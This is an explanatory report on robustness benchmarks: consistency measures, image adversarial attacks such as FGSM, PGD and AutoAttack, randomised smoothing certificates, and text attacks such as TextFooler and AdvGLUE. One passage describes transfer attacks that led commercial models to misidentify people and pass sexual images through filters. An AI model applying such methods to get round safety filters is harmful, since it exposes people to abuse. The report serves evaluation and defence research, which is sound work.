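# Robustness benchmarks as tests of whether AI models answer similar inputs consistently

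## What counts as a similar input and a consistent output

Robustness benchmarks are standard tests of whether an AI model keeps its answer when its input changes in a way that should make no difference. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or images with known correct answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A robustness benchmark adds altered copies of those items, such as a question with a typo, a photograph with noise over it, or a maths problem with new numbers. The deliberate change is called a perturbation, and the unaltered item is called the original item. Researchers first tested image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories, and later language models.

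Here is one multiple-choice question in four versions, with answers that a model might give.

| Version | Question | Options | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Which planet has the shortest year? | A Venus, B Mercury, C Mars, D Earth | B, Mercury |
| Typo | Which plnaet has the shortset year? | same | B, Mercury |
| Paraphrase | Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun? | same | A, Venus |
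| Reordered options | Which planet has the shortest year? | A Mars, B Earth, C Venus, D Mercury | B, Earth |

An ordinary benchmark contains only the top row, where the model gets full marks. The model loses the point when the question is paraphrased. It also loses the point when the options are reordered, because it picks B again but B is now a different planet. A program that compared letters would record agreement between the original and reordered questions, so the content of the answers has to be compared instead.

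### Three senses of "similar"

Similarity is easiest to measure in pixels or characters. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, and a researcher can set a limit, ε, on how far a perturbation may move them. The common ℓ∞ norm limits how much any pixel value may change, while the ℓ0 norm limits how many pixels may change. These limits are appealing because a program can check them, and for some models researchers can prove that no change within the limit will alter the answer.

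All of this assumes that a picture inside the limit still shows the same thing. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this assumption can fail badly. Working with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They then took a model proven to give the correct digit for 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Within that limit, they made new images meant to change which digit a person sees. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images that an automated method produced and on 12% of those that people made by hand. The guarantee was never broken, because it only required the model to keep its original answer, even when the image came to show a different digit.

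A better distance measure would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that always places same-category images nearer than different-category ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Text has the same problem, since "the shop is now open" and "the shop is not open" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings.

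Most text benchmarks aim to vary an input without changing its meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a perturbation as semantics-preserving when it leaves the expected correct answer unchanged and removes no information needed to reach it. This report uses "meaning-preserving" in the same sense from here on. A typo qualifies, and so do five stray quotation marks at the start of a prompt. But splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can break the logic of a question, in which case it doesn't qualify.

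Other researchers use different rules for which rewordings count as similar. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, keeps a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. This excludes pairs such as "Is there a fracture?" and "Can a fracture be ruled out?", to which a sensible reader gives opposite answers. The benchmark's filter rejected 93.3% of the rewordings based on negation. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) uses a looser rule. A rewording must keep the same correct label, not contradict the surrounding context, and fit the situation described. "You are too lazy to get out of bed" may therefore become "You lack the motivation to leave the comfort of your bed", although laziness and lack of motivation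 are not quite the same. A changed answer is stronger evidence against a model under the X-ray rule, because under the looser rule some of the change may reflect a real difference in meaning.

Similar inputs can also be problems of the same kind with different details. For example, if 4 pens cost 6 dollars, what do 10 pens cost? If 5 pens cost 10 dollars, what do 12 cost? The method is the same, but the correct answers are 15 and 24 dollars, so the tester can compare only whether the model is right each time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that varies school maths problems, for the finding that small symbolic changes or irrelevant clauses can greatly shift performance.

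Some altered inputs fall between those that keep the same meaning and those that add new details. *TsuGO* (2026) rotates and mirrors positions from the board game Go. The problem stays the same, but the winning move is at a different point on the board, so *TsuGO* has to rotate or mirror the reference answer in the same way before comparing answers.

### Invariance tests and contrast tests

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) popularised the format for language with its CheckList method. This kind of testing takes little effort because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that it is the same for both versions.

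It is also easy to pass for a bad reason. Imagine a model that answers "yes" to everything:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is 17 a prime number? | yes | yes |
| Is 17 a prime nubmer? | yes | yes |
| Is 18 a prime number? | no | yes |

The typo does not change this model's answer, and no other perturbation would, so its consistency is perfect. The third question reveals the flaw because it is a contrast test, in which a small change to the input should change the answer. If a pair counts as passed only when both answers are right, the model fails every such pair.

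Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built such tests for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. One item pairs a photograph with a true caption about two chow dogs standing face to face, and changing "two" to "three" makes the caption false. Another describes a man as an alcoholic and asks whether "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. If he is instead described as having very healthy habits, that answer is no longer likely. Adversarial examples are inputs altered so that a model's answer changes when the correct one does not, and Gardner and colleagues call them "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. They also point out that failing such a test reveals a fault, but passing it cannot show that none exists, since nobody can write out every nearby input. This limit applies well beyond their own work.

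*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models complete reworded factual statements with the same word. One baseline, much like the "yes" model, always gave the most common answer for the type of fact in question. It was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, one of the language models tested, was less consistent, at 61.1%, but more accurate, at 48.1%.

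Sadanandan and Behzadan found that, on questions about whether a finding is present, Google's medical model MedGemma-27B changed its answer under rewording for 9.4% of questions, against 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. When they replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger model kept 85.0% of its answers and the smaller one 66.4%. Some of the larger model's consistency may therefore come from the text of the question and not from the X-ray. The 85.0% is not an error rate, though, because a model that guesses "no" without the image will often match a correct "no" given with it. The ranking also reverses in the paper's main results for X-rays from the same hospital, which are counted per rewording and cover more types of question. There, the larger model changes its answer 10.6% of the time and the smaller one 6.7%.

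Tramèr and colleagues call a model over-sensitive if it changes its answer when nothing relevant has changed, and over-invariant if it keeps its answer when something relevant has. In their experiments on images of digits, training against over-sensitivity made over-invariance worse. Models that were more robust to small perturbations disagreed with people more often on images whose digit had changed.

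Contrast tests take labour, which makes it harder to run them alongside invariance tests every time. Gardner and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,000 contrast items take about one person-week to produce. They doubt that rules can replace this labour, because a program that reliably edits a question so that its answer changes must usually be able to answer the question already. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, used both kinds of test, but it ran contrast tests on only the two datasets for which suitable sets existed. Most benchmarks in this field use only invariance tests, and a model can score high on those even if its answers depend little on its input.

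### Consistency is not accuracy

Consistency means giving the same answer, right or wrong, to inputs that should receive the same answer. A model that says "Venus" to all four versions of the planet question is consistent. Suppose now that a tester puts 100 questions to a model, rewords each one, and asks again:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 72 | 8 |
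| **Wrong before** | 8 | 12 |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after rewording, even though 16 questions switched between right and wrong. If *b* questions out of *N* go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by (*b* − *c*)/*N*, while the share that switched is (*b* + *c*)/*N*. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the first formula, so comparing accuracy can hide instability. The second formula can also miss some instability, because a model may replace one wrong answer with another, and such a question stays in the bottom right cell.

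A model's accuracy can stay the same when questions are reworded, even though many of its individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from four benchmarks for 13 models and compared each model's answer to the original wording with its most frequent answer across all wordings. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. For OpenAI's GPT-4o on a sample of the MATH-500 problems, it was 79.2% both times, but 9.72% of the problems had changed between right and wrong. Since the totals match, half of those must have gone each way. The small model Qwen-3 1.7B also had unchanged accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a mismatch on 23.12% of questions. This is weaker evidence because the researchers also used a "not attempted" label on that test, so some of the mismatches may be between answering wrongly and declining to answer, neither of which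 scores a point.

How much of a model's error comes from wording? Srikanth and colleagues give a way to calculate it. Let θ be the share of a question's wordings that the model gets right. Two wordings drawn at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaged over all questions, the sum of these is the chance that the model earns the same credit on two phrasings of one problem:

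P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)]

Real models with 80% accuracy fall between two extremes. At one extreme, a model gets four fifths of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording, so its P_C is 1 and wording explains none of its errors. At the other, a model gets every question right in four wordings out of five, so its P_C is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and wording explains all of its errors.

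That 0.68 is also the lowest value possible at 80% accuracy. At 95% the minimum rises to 0.905, so a very accurate model scores as consistent almost regardless of what it does. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) derives a related limit for multiple-choice questions with reordered options. With *K* options, the share of questions on which the answer changes cannot exceed *K*(1 − accuracy), because the model must get each such question wrong at least once. With four options, the limit is 20% at 95% accuracy, and there is no limit below 75% accuracy. Even in that lower range, the paper found that more accurate models changed their answers less (a rank correlation of −0.881). Accuracy and consistency are distinct by definition but closely correlated in the data, so it is risky to compare the consistency of a strong model with that of a weak one.

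### Five measures on ten items

Most robustness results can be summarized with five numbers. In the invented example below, a model answers ten multiple-choice items, each in three versions. It picks the correct option in all three versions of items 1 to 5.

| Item | Correct | Original | Typo | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | – | right | right | right |
| 6 | B | B | B | C |
| 7 | C | C | A | C |
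| 8 | D | B | D | D |
| 9 | A | C | C | C |
| 10 | B | A | D | A |

A flip is a change of answer between two versions that should receive the same one.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | share of items on which at least one changed version gets a different answer from the original | items 6, 7, 8 and 10: 40% |
| Pairwise agreement | share of version pairs with matching answers | 22 of 30 pairs: 73% |
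| Average accuracy | share of right answers over all versions | 21 of 30: 70% |
| Worst-case accuracy | share of items answered correctly in every version | items 1 to 5: 50% |
| Accuracy drop | accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the changed versions | 70% − 70% = 0 |

For pairwise agreement, an item with *n* versions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the formula that Elazar and colleagues use, so each item here has three. Items 1 to 5 and item 9 match on all three, which gives 18 matching pairs, and the other four items match on one pair each.

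The same 30 answers give an accuracy drop of zero and a flip rate of 40%. Item 9 counts as perfectly consistent although the model never gets it right, and item 10 adds to the flip rate without affecting any accuracy figure. Of the five measures, only flip rate and pairwise agreement can be calculated without an answer key.

Two of the measures, flip rate and worst-case accuracy, also depend on how many versions the tester tries. Without the paraphrase column, the flip rate would be 30% and worst-case accuracy 60%. Adding a version can never lower the flip rate or raise worst-case accuracy, so a benchmark with ten rewordings per item will tend to produce worse scores than one with two, even if the model is just as stable. Average accuracy can rise or fall as versions are added.

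The names of these measures are not standard either. Elazar and colleagues call worst-case accuracy "Consistent-Acc" (29.5% for BERT-large, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 48.1%), and Faghih and colleagues call it "reliable capability". Romanou and colleagues use "worst-case accuracy" to mean the score under whichever type of perturbation lowers the total most, which in the example would be 70%, not 50%. Definitions of flip rate also vary. Sadanandan and Behzadan define theirs per question but give their main results per rewording. On the ten items, that switch would change the flip rate from 40% to 25%, since 5 of the 20 changed versions get a different answer from their original.

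### Where the changed versions come from

These numbers mean little unless the reader knows who or what produced the changed versions. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a school science test and reworded the answer options without changing their meaning. Accuracy rose by about 8 points when they replaced the correct option with the phrasing to which the model assigned the highest probability, and fell by about 12 points when they reworded only the wrong options.

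Robustness benchmarks get their test inputs from four sources. The first is attacks, which are automatic searches for a perturbation that makes a particular model fail. A score under attack estimates that model's worst-case performance, but the search takes many queries. People can also write changed versions by hand and check the meaning as they go, though the work involved keeps these sets small. Automatic rules and paraphrasing programs produce thousands of typos, layout changes and rewordings, which are closer to the inputs models receive in ordinary use, but some no longer ask the same question. Regenerated problems, with new names and numbers, test whether a model can repeat a method and make it harder to score well by memorising published answers.

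## Image benchmarks: attacks, corruptions and guarantees

Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could change an image classifier's answer almost at will by adding a perturbation too faint for a person to see. The altered images, which they called adversarial examples, often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different number of layers and ones trained on different images.

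### Searching for the worst picture

A classifier gives each category a score and answers with the highest. Its loss is a number that grows as the correct category's score falls behind the others. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network, whereas an attack leaves the network alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the problem like this:

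maximise L(g(z), c) over z, subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original image, *c* its correct category, *z* the altered image, *g*(*z*) the classifier's scores for *z*, L the loss and *d* the distance between *x* and *z*.

Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a bound of ε = 8/255 allows all the numbers in an image to change at once, each by up to 8 steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers.

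*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small steps do so much damage. For example, a classifier's score might be a weighted sum of those 3,072 numbers, with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves each number by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. If the directions are random, most of the steps cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.17.

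Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, J the loss, θ the network's weights and *y* the correct category. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training, which adds such images to the training data, reduced the error to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%.

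Later attacks take many smaller steps. The most common, projected gradient descent (PGD), recalculates the best direction after each step and moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the bound. It is worst-case accuracy over an enormous set of versions of each image rather than a handful. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so testers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

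For years, the upper limits that researchers published for accuracy under attack were far too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one conference relied on obfuscated gradients, which give an attack no useful direction to follow. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, even though their inventors had already tested them with tailored attacks.

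One cause is plain arithmetic. When a network is extremely confident, a computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can produce this effect without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that ignores scale:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The numerator of this loss is the highest score among the other categories minus the correct category's score, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct category scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 2, the loss is −2/8 = −0.25, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. Under attack, one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 79.67% when the attack used the ordinary loss and 41.16% when it used a version of this one.

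AutoAttack, the standard test for these image benchmarks, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are forms of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding the gradient. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For one MNIST defence, robust accuracy fell from the published 64.25% to zero.

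RobustBench ranks models by this test. It excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because such features often defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. The bound is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. These were some of the CIFAR-10 entries in April 2026:

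| Model | Accuracy on originals | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2023 model | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| 2024 model, ranked first | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

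MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It seemed to improve both models under AutoAttack. RobustBench also records the results of an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, which calculated its gradients using a smooth approximation of MeanSparse. Under that attack, both models did worse than the versions without MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the uncorrected 75.28% as the robust accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

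Progress at the top of the list has been slow. The leading entry dates from 2024, as do the newest of the 186 adversarially trained models that Bunzel collected from RobustBench. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the leading model has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images. Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that 30 robust ImageNet models scored on average 8.5 points lower than conventionally trained models of the same design.

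### Blur, snow and slowly changing pictures

Attacks find pictures that would almost never arise by chance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) instead tests how classifiers cope with the kinds of bad pictures that cameras produce. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Every model is tested on the same pictures, with no search for ones that fool it.

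Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (E_1,c^AlexNet + … + E_5,c^AlexNet)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, compares a network's error rates on corrupted images with AlexNet's, averaged over 15 types of corruption at different severities. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. But it also made fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9%, against 43.5%). The relative mCE accounts for this by subtracting each network's clean error before comparing them. ResNet-50 scored 105.0% on this measure, which means that it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did, and that its better mCE came from being more accurate on clean photographs. Some larger networks improved on both scores, with ResNeXt-101 reaching a relative mCE of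 80.1%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". The most severe may leave too little information in a picture to identify the object, so an error there is weak evidence of inconsistency. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the corruptions do not include rotating, shifting or partly covering the image.

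ImageNet-P, released alongside ImageNet-C, measures consistency directly. It turns a photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which the image slides sideways, tilts, brightens or changes in some other way by a tiny amount at a time. The flip probability is the share of successive frames between which the model's answer changes:

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾)]

There are *m* sequences of *n* frames, *i* runs over the sequences, *j* runs from 2 to *n*, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. For noise the rule is different. Each frame adds fresh noise to the original photograph, so the benchmark compares it with the first frame and not with the one before. The choice matters, as three invented sequences of a toucan show:

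| Answers over six frames | Changes from the previous frame | Differences from the first frame |
|---|---|---|
| toucan, toucan, hornbill, toucan, toucan, toucan | 2 of 5: 40% | 1 of 5: 20% |
| toucan, toucan, hornbill, hornbill, hornbill, hornbill | 1 of 5: 20% | 4 of 5: 80% |
| hornbill in all six | 0% | 0% |

The model in the last row is always wrong but still gets a perfect score. Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide a model's flip probability by AlexNet's and call the result the flip rate. If a model flips 40% of the time and AlexNet flips 50% of the time, the model's flip rate is 80%. This flip rate is a ratio between two models, whereas the one defined earlier is a share of items.

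When a photograph gradually changed in scale, the network ResNet-18 changed its answer between 15.6% of neighbouring frames, or nearly five times over 31 frames, with no attacker involved. This kind of stability can also improve without much protection against attacks. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken, reduced these answer changes by 41% on a smaller version of the benchmark.

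### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for a damaging perturbation with a proof that none exists within a certain distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible form of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method turns any classifier *f* into a new classifier *g*, which makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, runs *f* on them and returns the most common answer.

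Suppose *f* gives the winning answer on a share p_A of noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. Then *g* gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. Distance here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

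The proof works because a small perturbation leaves the new cloud of noisy copies mostly overlapping the old one, so the vote cannot change much. With two categories, Cohen and colleagues show that after a shift of length ‖δ‖ the winner keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the vote, where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% of the vote. The guarantee ends at a shift of 0.64, where the worst case is an even split.

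In practice, a tester has to estimate p_A and p_B from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen high probability.

A radius of 0.64 is small. On the 0 to 255 scale, it allows one colour value to change by 163, or a hundred values by 16 each. If all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture change equally, each can change by only 0.4. RobustBench allows each value to change by up to 4, and a certificate covering all of those perturbations would need a radius of about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Stronger noise makes it possible to certify larger radii but also makes the pictures harder to recognise. The classifier they used at radius 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and the one they used at 3.0 had 44%.

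### What each result proves

A successful attack proves that a failure exists, because anyone can run the model on the altered picture again. When an attack finds no failures, a tester can say only that "a specific attack was unable to find any", as Cohen and colleagues write. The MeanSparse entries show that this limit applies even to a strong standard test, since their apparent gains lasted only until someone tried a different attack.

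ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P estimate a model's average behaviour. They are the better guide to how it will perform in fog or with a shaky camera, provided the real conditions resemble the simulated ones. But average behaviour doesn't predict how the model would perform on images chosen to make it fail. In the weighted-sum example, random steps moved the score by 0.17, while chosen steps of the same size moved it by 9.6.

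A certificate guarantees that no attack within its radius can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover larger perturbations. The lack of a certificate doesn't prove that a model is fragile, because many proof methods are conservative and may fail to certify an image even when no permitted perturbation would change the model's answer.

Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues warn that for networks trained without certification in mind, the proven figure is often far too low to be informative.

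### Pixel distance and meaning

All of the attack scores and certificates above use pixel distance as a stand-in for whether two images have the same meaning. But a small pixel change can alter the meaning, and a large one can preserve it. In the example described earlier, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5. Brightening a photograph by 20/255 leaves the scene the same but exceeds the 8/255 bound at nearly every pixel. Shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, which is the largest change a pixel can undergo. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

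Robust models also categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers that had done well under attack. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the classifiers would favour different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two categories. Each classifier matched the human choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the trials involving its own pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice on 85.0% to 86.8% of trials.

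The four classifiers' scores had to average 50%, or chance level, because two of them disagree about every picture and the person must side with one. The experiment did find that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are unusually difficult, so this 14-point gap doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs.

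### Vision-language models

Researchers now apply the same tests to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on 49 kinds of alteration, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The largest drop for any model was about 34 points, caused by a resampling operation that a person might barely notice in a processing pipeline.

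Some of the alterations can change the correct answer to a question, but the benchmark keeps the original answer key. For example, turning a picture upside down can change which object is on top, and inverting its colours can change what colour a car is. On MMBench, turning pictures upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 most severe corruptions did, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 points. Saxena and colleagues read the first result as a sign that models expect pictures to be the right way up. Some of the drop may instead come from models that describe the altered picture correctly but are marked wrong.

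The benchmark also removes the pictures to measure how much a model needs them. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, scored 88.4% on MMBench with pictures and 40.2% without. On MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions, it scored 31.5% with pictures and 24.4% without. Because pictures add so little to its MMMU-Pro score, a small drop there when they are corrupted is poor evidence of robust vision. All of these figures are also accuracy drops, which can hide flips. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) instead lists removal among 20 corruptions meant to preserve the task, although a question about a diagram may be unanswerable without the diagram.

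Deliberate attacks still work on commercial systems too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 without access to their inner workings. They used several public CLIP models, which match pictures with text, as stand-ins, or surrogate models. They ran ordinary PGD against these and then showed the altered pictures to the commercial models. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or let sexual images past a filter, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

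Zhang and colleagues treat these rates as lower limits, because a real attacker could test many pictures in private and use only the ones that work. A failed attack in this setting is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on RobustBench. The attack may have failed because the surrogate differs from the target, and an attack on the target itself might have succeeded.

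## Text benchmarks built by attacking a model

Attacks on text need a different kind of search from attacks on pictures, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A text attack swaps letters, words or phrases, checks the model's response each time, and keeps the swaps that push the model towards an error. It also needs a way to reject swaps that change the meaning.

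### One sentence under attack

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms and needs only the model's answers and confidence scores. One target was a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One of the reviews read, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

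TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word *w* from the sentence *X* in turn and measures how far the model's confidence *F* in the correct label *Y* falls:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

Suppose the network is 90% confident that the review is negative. If its confidence drops to 70% without "contrived" and to 89% without "characters", the two words score 0.20 and 0.01, and the attack starts with "contrived". (These numbers are invented. The full formula has an extra term for cases where deleting the word already changes the answer.)

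The attack then collects up to 50 near-synonyms of the chosen word. It drops any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by a program that scores sentence similarity. If any of the remaining synonyms change the model's answer, the attack uses the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it uses the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. In this case, the attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the network gave the review the opposite label.

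The same attack lowered the accuracy of BERT, a much stronger language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews. It replaced about one word in six and needed 166 queries per review on average. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random but kept the synonym search, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, so most of the drop came from choosing which words to replace.

Human judges gave the original and altered reviews the same label 92% of the time. Agreement was lower, at 85%, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because small differences matter more there. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, but no longer does if "kid" is changed to "girl".

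### How AdvGLUE was built

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, combined TextFooler with 13 other methods to make AdvGLUE, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its material comes from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and covers five tasks:

| Task | Question put to the model |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? |
| QQP | Do these two questions mean the same? |
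| MNLI | Does the second text follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? |

Five of the 14 methods change individual words, for example by splitting "huge" into "hu ge". Another five paraphrase whole sentences or add distractions to them, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true". The remaining four supply test items that people wrote or built from templates, including some from ANLI and CheckList.

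To build AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues attacked three surrogate models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept a sentence altered to fool one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two. They then discarded word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. The film review above would have failed this test, since TextFooler replaced three of its 12 words. Among paraphrases, they kept those that a similarity program scored highest.

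Five people then labelled each remaining example. It survived only if at least four of them agreed and their answer matched the original label. For two of the tasks, this is what happened to every 100 word-level attacks that had succeeded against a surrogate:

| Outcome | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool the other surrogates | 62 | 41 |
| Changed too many words | 16 | 39 |
| Too little agreement among the five people | 8 | 9 |
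| People agreed on a different label | 4 | 5 |
| Kept | 10 | 6 |

When people read the examples generated by Wang and colleagues, they rejected about 53% for SST-2 and 71% for MNLI, a poor record for attacks designed to preserve meaning. On SST-2, people rejected about 3 in every 100 successful typo attacks, compared with 16 in every 100 from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of all the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead people too, but their breakdown supports a weaker claim. Most of the rejected examples never reached a human reader, and a sentence can be valid even if it fails to fool a second model.

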